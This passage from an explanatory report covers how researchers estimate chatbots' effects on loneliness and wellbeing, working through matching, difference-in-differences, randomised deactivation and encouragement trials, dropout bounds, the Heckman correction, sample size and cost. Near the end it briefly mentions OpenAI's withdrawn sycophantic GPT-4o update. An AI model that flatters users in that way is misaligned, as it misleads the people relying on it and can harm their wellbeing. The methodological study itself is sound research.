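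Replika users may have been lonelier to begin with, so the researchers matched them with similar people. They estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of belonging to the Replika group given their posts in the earlier year. The estimate used how often people posted, their word choice, and how often their posts showed signs of loneliness or mental illness. The team divided the scores into 100 bands and kept the 70 with enough people from each group, which left 1,984 Replika users. Matching reduced the largest difference between the groups on any of these characteristics from 0.42 to 0.23 SD, just below the team's limit of 0.25.

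The researchers then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control group's change from the Replika group's change, as in the follow-up surveys. The table gives the results, which appear to be percentage-point differences in the share of a person's posts or, in the last row, of their words.

| Language in posts | Compared with users of general chatbots | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with users of neither |
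|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28, not significant | +0.54 |
| Interpersonal focus | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |

Most of these changes are worrying, but earlier research has linked the last one to better psychological health. Replika users' language about grief also became more pleasant and more intense than that of chatbot and voice-assistant users, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as a sign that people were working through difficult emotions. It did not clearly differ from the language of people who used neither. Some results changed direction depending on the control group. For example, Replika users began to post more often relative to voice-assistant users, but less often relative to the other two groups.

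The consistent rise in language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts deserves attention, but it is weak evidence that Replika caused harm. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of stable characteristics, but not of a bereavement that led someone both to install Replika and to write about being alone. The date of a first forum post is also only a rough guide to when someone began using the app.

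The matching could have created part of the difference. On average, loneliness language appears to have barely changed among Replika users while it fell in the control groups. Someone in a voice-assistant forum who matched a lonely Replika user may have had an unusually bad year and then returned to normal. If Replika users are usually lonelier than voice-assistant users, the same level of loneliness would have been closer to normal for them and less likely to fall. The gap between the groups would then have widened even if Replika had no effect.

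Writing about loneliness is also different from being lonely, and people in a forum about companion apps have many occasions to discuss it. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in tests, but most of the posts they flag can still be false positives if what they look for is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 posts express suicidal thoughts, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of the posts that do and 90% of those that don't. It will flag 18 of the 20, along with 98 posts that don't express suicidal thoughts. These errors cancel out in a comparison between groups if they are equally common in each, but the classifiers might make more of them on posts mourning a change to someone's Replika.

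Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. One used a chatbot to rehearse what he wanted to say to a friend. Another felt that Replika was enough for her and no longer saw a need for friends. Both might appear in a log as regular users who often talked about friendship.

### Urgent-care visits among Ash users

A survey about doctor visits and days off work can be as misleading as language, even though these behaviours seem more objective. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning*, surveyed people who had signed up for the mental-health chatbot Ash six months earlier and had at least one chronic illness. They compared 169 active users, who had used Ash at least six times, with 73 people who had used it at most once.

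Among active users, 9.5% reported two or more urgent care visits in the past six months, compared with 23.3% of non-users. Active users were also less likely to miss work or school at least monthly because of their mental health (24.2% compared with 45.2%). The paper estimates that an employer with 1,000 staff might save about a million dollars a year from the difference in absences.

The study can't establish that Ash prevented any of these visits or absences. Participants answered only once, so nobody knows how often each group had gone to urgent care before signing up. Active users were also more likely to take their medication regularly (91.7% compared with 76.4%). Ash may have helped them do so, but people who keep using a health app may also be more inclined to follow other health advice. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which epidemiologists call the healthy-adherer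 effect.

The team invited 5,879 active users and 15,270 non-users to take the survey, but only 4.5% and 0.7%, respectively, completed it. Reminders offered non-users an additional gift card. Repeat urgent-care visits could have been equally common in both groups, at 9.5%, but non-users who had made them may have been more interested in a health survey. If 1.7% of these non-users replied, compared with 0.6% of the others, about 23% of the non-users who replied would have reported repeat visits. A difference of about one percentage point in response rates among non-users could therefore account for the entire result.

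Other results are also reasons for caution. The groups did not clearly differ in emergency-department visits (34.3% and 37.0%), sleep quality or visits to therapists. When the researchers used the full range of answers about urgent care instead of dividing them at two visits, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Active users did significantly better on seven of the 17 main outcomes, which is more than chance would normally produce. But many of these differences could exist because active users were more conscientious or had been healthier all along.

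Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the lead author received a stipend from the company for this research. The fourth declared no competing interests. These ties are a good reason for an independent team to repeat the work, although they do not make the figures wrong, and the paper reports most of its limitations. Van Swearingen and colleagues recommend following people over time and checking their answers against insurance claims. Claims data would correct memory errors, but researchers would still need a fair comparison group.

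### Privacy and consent

To use behaviour as evidence, researchers often have to link what someone told a chatbot to what happened in the rest of their life. Each link makes the data more informative, but also more harmful if it leaks. An employer or insurer could do far more damage with a person's name, chats and hospital visits together than with any one of them alone.

Automated analysis reduces how much of users' conversations other people see. In Phang and colleagues' study, OpenAI's classifiers processed the conversations without human review, and the team kept only the resulting labels. BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?* describes a similar approach in a study of 1.5 million chats. But to follow heavy users over time and compare their logs with their survey answers, Phang's team had to attach the labels to internal user identifiers. A label such as "potentially dependent" is sensitive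 even if nobody has read the conversation behind it, and nobody can check whether it is right if they aren't allowed to read that conversation.

The studies also differ in what people had agreed to. Ash users consented to research when they signed up, though someone who downloads a mental-health app while distressed may not read the terms closely. Phang and colleagues believe that users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, but for the log analysis they cite OpenAI's data policy and mention no separate opt-in. The Reddit users had posted publicly under pseudonyms, but they may not have expected researchers to estimate how often they expressed suicidal thoughts over two years. Yuan and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, replaced usernames with codes and paraphrased the posts they quoted. They also warn against using such classifiers to judge individuals.

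People may write differently if they know that someone is analysing their words. One man Yuan and colleagues interviewed had tried to find out whether his chats were linked to his account, because he wanted nothing traceable. If users hide their distress for this reason, a developer's logs will show less of it even though the users feel no better.

Asking for explicit consent respects people's choices but makes the sample less representative, since those with the most to hide are probably the least likely to agree. Researchers can keep more of them in the study by asking for separate consent to use visit counts, message content and medical records, and by letting people withdraw later. Ines, for example, might let researchers compare her late-night visits with her sick days but refuse to let any program read what she wrote about her former partner. An independent organisation could link the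 data, so the developer never sees the medical records and the hospital never sees the chats.

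## Confounding and the study designs that deal with it

Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier than light users. In MIT and OpenAI's four-week trial of ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues found that participants who talked to it for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a similar pattern among users of AI companions, where people with few social ties who sought emotional support from a chatbot had lower wellbeing. These correlations don't establish that chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people also have more reason to use them.

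Suppose Ines chats for an hour every night and is lonelier than a colleague who uses the same assistant only for work. The chats may have made her lonelier by replacing calls to her sister. Her loneliness may instead have led her to chat. The break-up may have caused both, by leaving her alone in the flat and awake at one in the morning. Loneliness and chatting could also reinforce each other. Or the chatbot may be helping, and she would be lonelier still without it. In every case, a single survey would record a lot of chatting and a high loneliness score.

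A developer needs to know which explanation is right before acting on the association. Limiting the length of chats could help if long chats cause loneliness, but if loneliness leads people to chat longer, a limit could deprive them of one of their few comforts.

### One trial, two kinds of comparison

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to type to ChatGPT, talk to a version with a neutral voice, or talk to one with a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters, or anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. But participants chose how much time to spend chatting.

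Because the team assigned the mode and conversation type at random, a clear difference between the assigned groups would be evidence that the mode or conversation type had an effect. In the latest version of the paper, from October 2025, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes whatever their condition.

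The trial could still have missed small effects of the assigned conditions. Each mode had about 327 people, so by the rule of thumb used earlier, the difference between two modes would have to be about 0.22 SD for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for people's loneliness at the start would make somewhat smaller differences detectable with the same probability.

The comparison of heavy and light users is not causal, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Two participants might start out equally lonely, but if one's flatmate moves out in the second week, she may feel lonelier and chat more in the evenings. Adjusting for loneliness at the start can't correct for this, because the two were equally lonely then. OpenAI describes the association between longer daily use and worse outcomes as a correlation. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT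 Use and Loneliness* reports that Fang was also wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, put more emphasis on the assigned conditions. It reported that voice initially seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. Some of its results, including the small differences in loneliness described earlier, came from comparisons adjusted for time spent chatting. This adjustment can undo the protection that random assignment gives, because the assigned condition may affect how long people chat.

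For example, suppose voice has no effect on loneliness but makes everyone chat for ten minutes longer a day. In the text group, contented people chat for 5 minutes a day and lonely people for 15. In the voice group, contented people chat for 15 minutes and lonely people for 25. If a researcher compares people who chatted for 15 minutes, all the text users are lonely and all the voice users are contented, so voice would seem to reduce loneliness. Real data would be messier, but a weaker form of the same bias could produce small differences like those in the first version. The latest version is therefore the one to cite, and it doesn't support choosing voice over text to reduce loneliness.

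### Following people for a year

Researchers can learn more about what came first by surveying the same people repeatedly. Folk and Dunn (2026) did this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the year-long University of British Columbia study mentioned earlier. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia and completed four surveys. If the surveys were spread evenly over the year, they were about four months apart, not three as 404 Media reported.

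Researchers often analyse this kind of data with a lagged model, which uses answers from one survey to predict answers in the next. A simple version has two equations:

later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use + error

later chatbot use = *c* × earlier chatbot use + *d* × earlier loneliness + error

Both *b* and *d* can be positive. If *b* is positive, heavier users tend to be lonelier at the next survey than lighter users who started out equally lonely. If *d* is positive, lonelier people tend to use chatbots more at the next survey than less lonely people whose earlier use was the same.

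Folk and Dunn found associations between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions, but these depended on how they measured loneliness. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness when they measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

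The order of the surveys rules out some explanations. Loneliness that began in August can't have caused someone to use a chatbot in April. But a third factor can affect chatbot use quickly and loneliness slowly. Ines's break-up might lead her to chat every night in April, while her loneliness gets worse only in the summer, as the couple's shared friends stop calling. Her chatbot use in April would then predict her loneliness in August even if using the chatbot had no effect on it.

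Measurement error can also create a false effect. Suppose nobody's loneliness changes over the year and chatbots have no effect on it, but lonelier people use them more, with a correlation of 0.3. If the loneliness measure has a reliability of 0.7, the first equation will still give a *b* of about 0.08. This would predict that someone who uses chatbots 1 SD more than another person with the same loneliness score will score 0.08 SD higher at the next survey. This happens because the first score only partly reflects how lonely people are, and their chatbot use contains some of the missing information.

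Chatbot use predicted loneliness on the single question but not on the broader measure, and single questions are usually less reliable than longer scales. But chatbot use may also have a real effect on emotional isolation that takes longer to appear on a more stable measure. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each person's answers with their own average, as with daily mood reports. In the example, this would remove the false effect entirely, because nobody's loneliness changes, but it would not help with a break-up that occurs between two surveys.

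A lagged model also estimates associations only over the interval between surveys. If a long chat at night makes people feel worse the next day and the feeling passes within a week, surveys four months apart will mostly miss it. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* notes that all the data were self-reported, so they may be affected by reporting bias.

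The Association for Psychological Science reports that even small increases in chatbot use "made a difference on measures of loneliness", which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their results make it more plausible that one-off surveys find lonelier heavy users partly because people who lack company turn to chatbots. The results are also a good reason to test in an experiment whether chatbot use makes people lonelier.

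### Comparing people who made different choices

When researchers can't randomise, they can match chatbot users with similar non-users and compare how much each group changes, as Yuan and colleagues did with Replika users on Reddit. This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had taken up the chatbot.

Suppose the share of posts expressing loneliness rises from 2% to 3% to 4% over three successive periods among people who later use the chatbot, while it stays at 2% in the control group. In the next period, after the first group starts using the chatbot, its share is 5% and the control group's is still 2%. The chatbot group's average has risen from 3% before chatbot use to 5% after, so the method attributes an increase of two percentage points to the chatbot. But the share was already rising by one point per period and would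 have reached 5% if that trend had continued.

Researchers can look for such trends if they have several measurements from before people started. Similar trends beforehand make the comparison more credible, although a sudden event such as a bereavement could still distort it.

### Taking AI away

In the trial mentioned earlier, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, researchers took AI away from people who already used it every day. Dora Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, recruited 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day.

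A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including any sent from a phone. It could not detect someone using a different assistant on a phone, so the team asked participants whether they had broken the rules. The control group stopped using AI for one day, instead of not at all, so that the two groups would have more similar expectations and dropout rates, though more people still dropped out of the control group.

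The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the control group, in standard deviations. The results are averages over the study period unless the table gives another time.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
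| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.05, just short of significant |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | 0.08, not significant |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | 0.58, not significant |
| Emotional state two weeks after the trial | +0.08 | 0.29, not significant |

Emotional state did not differ significantly during the two weeks either, nor did broader psychological wellbeing. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues list more time spent socialising among the significant effects. The average difference in socialising time was not significant, but it grew significantly over the two weeks.

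The effect on loneliness is small, at 0.10 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the two-week group would be less lonely than about 54% of the control group. The estimate is also uncertain, since a p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD.

The researchers chose a sample size that could detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than a single comparison would have, but the estimate still had to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the study would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate in the right direction would have been nearly twice the true effect or more. The estimate of 0.10 SD may therefore be too high, and a larger trial should be designed to detect a smaller effect.

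The figure two weeks later is larger, but it comes from only 442 people and a different analysis, and the gap between the two estimates is small enough to be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that the benefit grew. The two-week group also still reported using AI less than the control group did, although ChatGPT's usage records, which fewer people shared, showed no significant difference. The lasting effect could therefore come from the break itself, from using AI less afterwards, or from people still thinking of themselves as having cut down.

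### Why people may have felt less lonely

Participants knew which group they were in, and the researchers paid the two-week group far more for abstaining. People who give up AI for two weeks may expect to feel closer to others, or may attend more closely to their conversations. One day without AI is unlikely to create the same expectation. If participants had mainly wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have reported better moods too, but they did not. Expectations about social life in particular could still explain the results, since several of the clearest effects concerned social contact.

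Participants' written comments suggest how a break could affect loneliness. In about 8% of comments, people in the two-week group described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. About 42% described better social interactions, but the same share reported little or no change.

In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Zhao and colleagues also estimated that more time with others and greater satisfaction with it, both measured after a week, accounted for part of the effect on loneliness. This estimate is open to confounding because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI, but not to see more people. A visit from an old friend that week, for example, could have led someone to socialise more and feel less lonely regardless of the break.

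The effect on loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not depend on how much time they normally spent with AI each day. This may be because AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. But early adopters may also differ from later ones in their jobs or social lives, and the team couldn't randomise when people opened an account.

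The study's main limitation as evidence about emotionally supportive chatbots is that participants mostly used AI for other purposes. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, a fifth said they never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. People who use a chatbot for emotional support may find it harder to replace than people who use it for recipes, especially at one in the morning, when there may be nobody awake to talk to. They might also have refused to take part, since the team accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

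The trial nevertheless weakens the common assumption that chatbots increase loneliness only among people who use them for companionship. If practical use can reduce contact with other people, a developer who looks for loneliness only among companion-app users may miss an effect on a much larger group.

### What to randomise

Researchers can randomise access to a chatbot, the version people get, encouragement to use it, or a break from it.

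| What researchers assign | Question | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Does offering people the chatbot help them? | The control group may use another chatbot |
| Version | Does one way of replying help more than another? | Both versions could be worse than no chatbot |
| Encouragement | How does use affect people who start because someone encouraged them? | Says nothing about people who would use it anyway |
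| Withdrawal | How does a break affect people who already use it? | Participants know that they have stopped |

The Mexican trial of Mindsurf randomised access to the app, so it could show what a health service would gain by offering it. Such trials are becoming harder to run with general assistants because more people have already used one. Randomly assigning participants to different versions of an assistant avoids this problem, and a developer can often do so without participants knowing which version they have. Kirk and colleagues used this design to compare warm and cold models.

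Withdrawal shows what happens when existing users stop, which isn't necessarily the reverse of what happened when they started. If Ines lost touch with a friend during a year of nightly chats, two weeks without the chatbot may not restore the friendship. The break may also cause discomfort that would pass after a month. Withdrawing a chatbot from someone who relies on it in a crisis could be dangerous, so a trial would have to exclude such people or provide other support. The people whose dependence is most concerning would then be largely missing from the results.

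In an encouragement design, everyone is free to use the chatbot, but researchers randomly choose some people to receive reminders, a demonstration or a small reward for trying it. Nobody has to give up an assistant they already use, and participants can choose when to use it, as they would in ordinary life. The difficulty is estimating the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the encouragement.

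### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

In a hypothetical trial, researchers send reminders about a supportive chatbot to half the participants. In that group, 70% use the chatbot, compared with 30% of the others, and average wellbeing is 0.06 SD higher. The 0.06 SD difference is the intention-to-treat effect because it compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the chatbot.

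If the reminders improved wellbeing only by getting more people to use the chatbot, the whole difference must come from the extra 40% who did so. Dividing by their share gives the effect on them:

effect among people moved to use it = difference between assigned groups / difference in use = 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15 SD

Statisticians call these people compliers, because whether they use the chatbot depends on which group they are in. The next table gives average wellbeing out of 100 for the three kinds of people in the trial, assuming an SD of 10 points. The chatbot raises wellbeing by 1.5 points, or 0.15 SD, in everyone who uses it.

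| People who would use the chatbot | Share | Wellbeing without reminders | Wellbeing with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without reminders | 30% | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Only with reminders | 40% | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| In neither case | 30% | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 50.45 | 51.05 |

The averages for the two groups differ by 0.6 points, and dividing by 0.40 gives the correct effect of 1.5 points. But if researchers compared users with non-users in the group that got reminders, the users would average 47.2 and the non-users 60. The chatbot would seem to lower wellbeing by almost 13 points, although it helped everyone who used it. Because the unhappiest people used it most, their existing unhappiness would look like an effect of the chatbot.

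The figure of 0.15 SD depends on several assumptions besides random assignment:

- The reminders affect wellbeing only by getting people to use the chatbot. If a friendly weekly message raises everyone's wellbeing by 0.02 SD on its own, only 0.04 is left to divide by 0.40, and the effect of use is 0.10. The assumption also fails if people who would have used the chatbot anyway now use it more.
- The reminders put nobody off. If they annoy some people into deleting the app, the calculation mixes the effect of starting with the effect of stopping.
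- One person's use does not affect other participants. This could fail if a student who gets reminders talks to the chatbot instead of to a friend in the control group.
- Researchers measure use correctly. If people exaggerate their use after a reminder and the true difference is 30 points, the effect is 0.20 SD.

Randomisation doesn't guarantee any of these assumptions, and researchers can only partly test them. For example, they could send a third group equally friendly messages that don't mention the chatbot, to find out whether the attention alone helps.

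An encouragement trial also needs many more people than a trial in which everyone follows their assignment. It would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 SD, compared with about 700 for a difference of 0.15 SD. Even with 4,400 people in each group, the 95% interval for the effect among compliers would run from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD.

The same calculation applies, but only roughly, to the deactivation trial. Of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had fully complied, compared with 92% of the control group, who had to abstain for only one day. Dividing the effect of 0.10 SD on loneliness by 0.81 gives about 0.12 SD among those who complied for two weeks, assuming that everyone who broke the rules kept using AI exactly as before. But someone who broke the rules on the tenth day had still gone nine days without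 AI. If those days helped, 0.12 SD overstates the effect of a full two weeks.

The relevant figure depends on the decision. In the invented trial, a health service deciding whether to send reminders needs the 0.06, because it can't make people use the chatbot. The 0.15 is the average effect for people who would try the chatbot only after a reminder. Neither figure applies directly to Ines, who opens the chatbot every night without a reminder.

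## Dropout, cost and delay

At the end of a study, researchers can compare only the people who are still answering. A participant who stops replying after two months may have recovered, deleted the app and lost interest in surveys about it, or may feel too low to open their email. The chatbot looks less helpful than it is if the people who recovered leave, and more helpful if those who got worse do.

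If users who improve and users who get worse both drop out, the average may still be right, but the evaluation will miss the most important results. Suppose 10 of 100 users gain 20 points on a wellbeing scale, 10 lose 20 points and 80 stay the same. If the 20 people who changed all stop answering, the average change is still zero, but the developer will conclude that the chatbot affected nobody.

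### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians classify missing answers by what their absence depends on. Answers are missing completely at random if their absence is unrelated to the people or how they are doing, as when a server fault deletes every twentieth survey. This makes the results less precise but does not bias them. Answers are missing at random if their absence depends only on information the researchers have recorded, such as people's scores at the start. They are missing not at random if their absence depends on the missing answers themselves, even among people with the same recorded information.

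Suppose 50 of 100 users start out mildly distressed and 50 severely distressed. Later the mild group averages 70 out of 100 on wellbeing and the severe group 40, so the true average is 55. If 45 people in the mild group reply but only 25 in the severe group do, the average among the replies is about 59. Researchers can correct this by weighting the replies. Counting each reply from the severe group twice and each reply from the mild group 1.11 times brings the average back to 55.

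Weighting works here because the severely distressed people who replied were doing as well, on average, as those who did not. If the 25 who replied had averaged 50 and the 25 who did not had averaged 30, the weighted average would be 60, but the true average would still be 55.

Researchers can't tell from the replies alone which situation a study is in, because the answers that would settle it are missing. They can get some of those answers by trying especially hard to reach a random sample of the people who didn't reply, for instance by phoning and offering more money. If nearly everyone in that sample responds, researchers can use their results to estimate those of the other people who didn't reply.

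### What the missing people could change

In a hypothetical trial, researchers assign 100 people to a chatbot and 100 to a control group. In the chatbot group, 80 people complete the last survey and 60 of them (75%) have improved. In the control group, 90 people complete it and 54 of them (60%) have improved. The chatbot seems to help an extra 15 people in every 100, but that figure leaves out the 30 participants who didn't complete the survey.

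| Assumption about the people who left | Improved, chatbot group | Improved, control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| They improved as often as those who stayed | 75 of 100 | 60 of 100 | +15 |
| None of them improved | 60 | 54 | +6 |
| None improved in the chatbot group, all did in the control group | 60 | 64 | −4 |
| All improved in the chatbot group, none did in the control group | 80 | 54 | +26 |

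The last two rows are the worst-case bounds. Whatever happened to the missing people, the difference among these 200 participants lies between −4 and +26 points. The range is 30 points wide because 20% of one group and 10% of the other are missing. It does not include the uncertainty due to chance, which would give the 15-point gain a 95% interval of about 1 to 29 even if the people who left were just like those who stayed.

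Such extreme assumptions are rarely plausible, so it also helps to work out what would erase the benefit. If people who left the control group improved as often as those who stayed, the benefit disappears only if none of the 20 missing chatbot users improved. That is conceivable if they left because the chatbot was making them miserable, but much less so if most of them had changed their phone numbers.

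Some trials count everyone who leaves as not improved, which gives a gain of 6 points here. This favours whichever group lost fewer people, so it is less cautious than it looks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, it would favour the group that gave up AI for two weeks. Of that group's 306 members, 263 (85.9%) completed the last survey of the main study, compared with 237 of the 319 people (74.3%) who gave up AI for one day. Payment may partly explain the difference, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining and the one-day group $5.71. For any yes-or-no outcome in that survey, the worst-case bounds would be about 40 points apart. They would be about 10 points apart in the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which kept about 95% of its participants for two to three weeks.

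The deactivation team dealt with the gap in two ways. Their main analysis used full-information maximum likelihood, which finds the estimates that make all the recorded answers most probable, so it includes the surveys people completed before leaving. They also ran a weighted analysis and got similar results. But both methods rely on the assumption that answers are missing at random, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumption holds.

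The main effect on loneliness was 0.10 SD, and about a quarter of the control group was missing at the end. By a rough calculation, the effect would disappear if those missing people were about 0.4 SD less lonely than the analysis implies, and the two-week group's missing members were as lonely as it implies. This somewhat overstates the possible bias from dropout, because many of the missing people had answered earlier surveys that also count towards the estimate.

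### A year with Character.AI

Dropout is a much larger problem over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of the companion service Character.AI. After an average of 362 days, 439 of them (37.1%) replied to a follow-up survey.

Most of the others could not be reached. The team had recruited through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, and 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active there. Of the roughly 480 people the researchers could still reach, more than nine in ten replied. In line with Prolific's rules, the team had collected no names or other identifying details, so it had no other way to find people who left the site. Protecting participants' privacy in this way makes a long study harder to complete.

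Heavier chatbot users and happier people were less likely to return for the second survey. The odds of returning fell by about 37% for each standard deviation of heavier use at the start, and by about 27% for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing. Comparing the simple averages from the two surveys is therefore misleading. Agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure includes everyone and the second only the people who returned, who were less happy to begin with.

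Zhang and colleagues report that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing, but the links are small and indirect. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavier use at that point was associated with lower wellbeing. Together, these links imply that someone whose initial use was 1 SD above average would be expected to have wellbeing about 0.03 SD lower a year later. The figure was 0.02 SD for companionship use, as judged from people's own descriptions. Initial use had no significant direct association with later wellbeing.

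The team's explanation, which fits their data, is that heavier users spent less time with other people in person. But later use, time with others and later wellbeing all come from the second survey, so unhappiness could equally have led people to withdraw from friends and keep chatting.

### The Heckman correction

Zhang and colleagues dealt with the missing 63% by using a method named after the economist James Heckman. Unlike ordinary weighting, it allows for answers that are missing not at random, but it requires strong assumptions.

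The researchers begin with everyone who took the first survey and predict who will return. A probit model combines each person's first answers into a score *s*, and

P(return) = Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *s*. A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of returning. For each person who did return, they then calculate the inverse Mills ratio:

λ = φ(s) / Φ(s)

where φ(s) is the height of the curve at *s*. The ratio is about 0.2 for someone with a 90% chance of returning, 1.0 for someone with a 37% chance and 1.8 for someone with a 10% chance. The researchers add it to the equation that predicts later wellbeing.

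Someone who had a 10% chance of returning and did return probably had a strong reason that the first survey missed. Perhaps she had become lonely and was glad to be asked. If such reasons are also associated with low wellbeing, people with a high ratio will have lower wellbeing than their first answers predict. The equation can estimate that pattern and separate it from the association between chatbot use and wellbeing.

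The correction assumes that the unmeasured influences on returning and on wellbeing jointly follow a normal distribution. If they don't, the correction can be wrong and may even add bias. The method works much better when the data include a variable that affects whether people return but has no direct effect on wellbeing. Without one, the ratio comes almost entirely from information already in the wellbeing equation, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the other variables there.

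In this study, the best candidate is the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific with approval. An increase of one standard deviation in this number doubled the odds of returning, and the researchers left it out of their wellbeing equations. That is reasonable if experience with surveys only makes people easier to find. But someone who does hundreds of paid surveys may be out of work or stuck at home, and either could lower their wellbeing over the following year. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't remove all bias from factors they did not observe.

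### How many people a trial needs

Recruiting more people does not remove the bias from dropout. If the same kinds of people are missing, a larger sample only makes the biased estimate more precise. A trial also needs enough participants to detect an effect. The sample sizes given so far came from a rule of thumb based on how much averages vary by chance.

With *n* people in each group and scores measured in standard deviations, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of trials, the true effect *d* has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for *n* gives

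n per group = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The last two columns of the table allow for dropout rates of 20%, which the deactivation team planned for, and 63%, which occurred in the Character.AI study.

| True effect | People per group at the end | To recruit per group, 20% dropout | To recruit per group, 63% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 175 | 220 | 470 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 1,960 | 4,230 |
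| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 7,850 | 16,930 |

All three effects are realistic: they match the results for access to Mindsurf, a break from AI and personalised advice.

Adjusting for each person's starting score multiplies these sample sizes by 1 − r², where *r* is the correlation between starting and final scores. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of people needed, but detecting a difference of 0.05 SD still takes about 3,200 people per group remaining at the end of the trial.

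### What participants cost

The deactivation team paid up to $22.25 for completing the surveys, plus the bonuses for abstaining. If everyone had completed everything and followed the rules, the bill would have been

306 × ($22.25 + $80) + 319 × ($22.25 + $5.71) ≈ $40,200

The true figure was lower because some people left or broke the rules. It excludes the researchers' salaries, Prolific's fees, the browser extension and the work of screening 7,900 people to find 625. An OpenAI grant helped pay participants. The team says OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, and that they decided to study ChatGPT before receiving the money.

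At the same rates, a trial with equal groups and 20% dropout would cost about $255,000 in payments to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, and about $1 million to detect 0.05 SD. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot would not have to pay anyone to abstain, but detecting 0.05 SD would still cost about $350,000 with surveys alone at $22.25 each. Testing 50 small changes a year this way would cost over $17 million in participant payments.

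Observational studies are far cheaper. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $4 each for the first survey and $10 for the second, or about $9,100 in total for a year of follow-up. Much of the saving comes from letting people use Character.AI as they liked, which is also why the study can't establish what effects the chatbot caused.

Collecting ten million thumbs-up ratings, by comparison, costs a developer little more than collecting ten thousand. The larger number reduces random error but doesn't bring a rating any closer to measuring wellbeing. The price of collecting ratings also excludes the consequences when they mislead. OpenAI's release and withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, caused problems for the company and its users.

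### Models change before the results arrive

Researchers with more money can recruit more participants, but they still have to wait six months to measure a six-month outcome, such as whether a user has stopped writing to her assistant at night. By then, she may be talking to a different model.

Luettgau and colleagues tested the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o in a trial that ran in July 2025. They published the results that November, 18 months after the version's date. Follow-up added very little to this delay, because all the data were collected in about five weeks. Most of the delay came from the model already being over a year old when the trial began and from the months between the last survey and publication. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although developers could still use it through the company's API (OpenAI, 2026).

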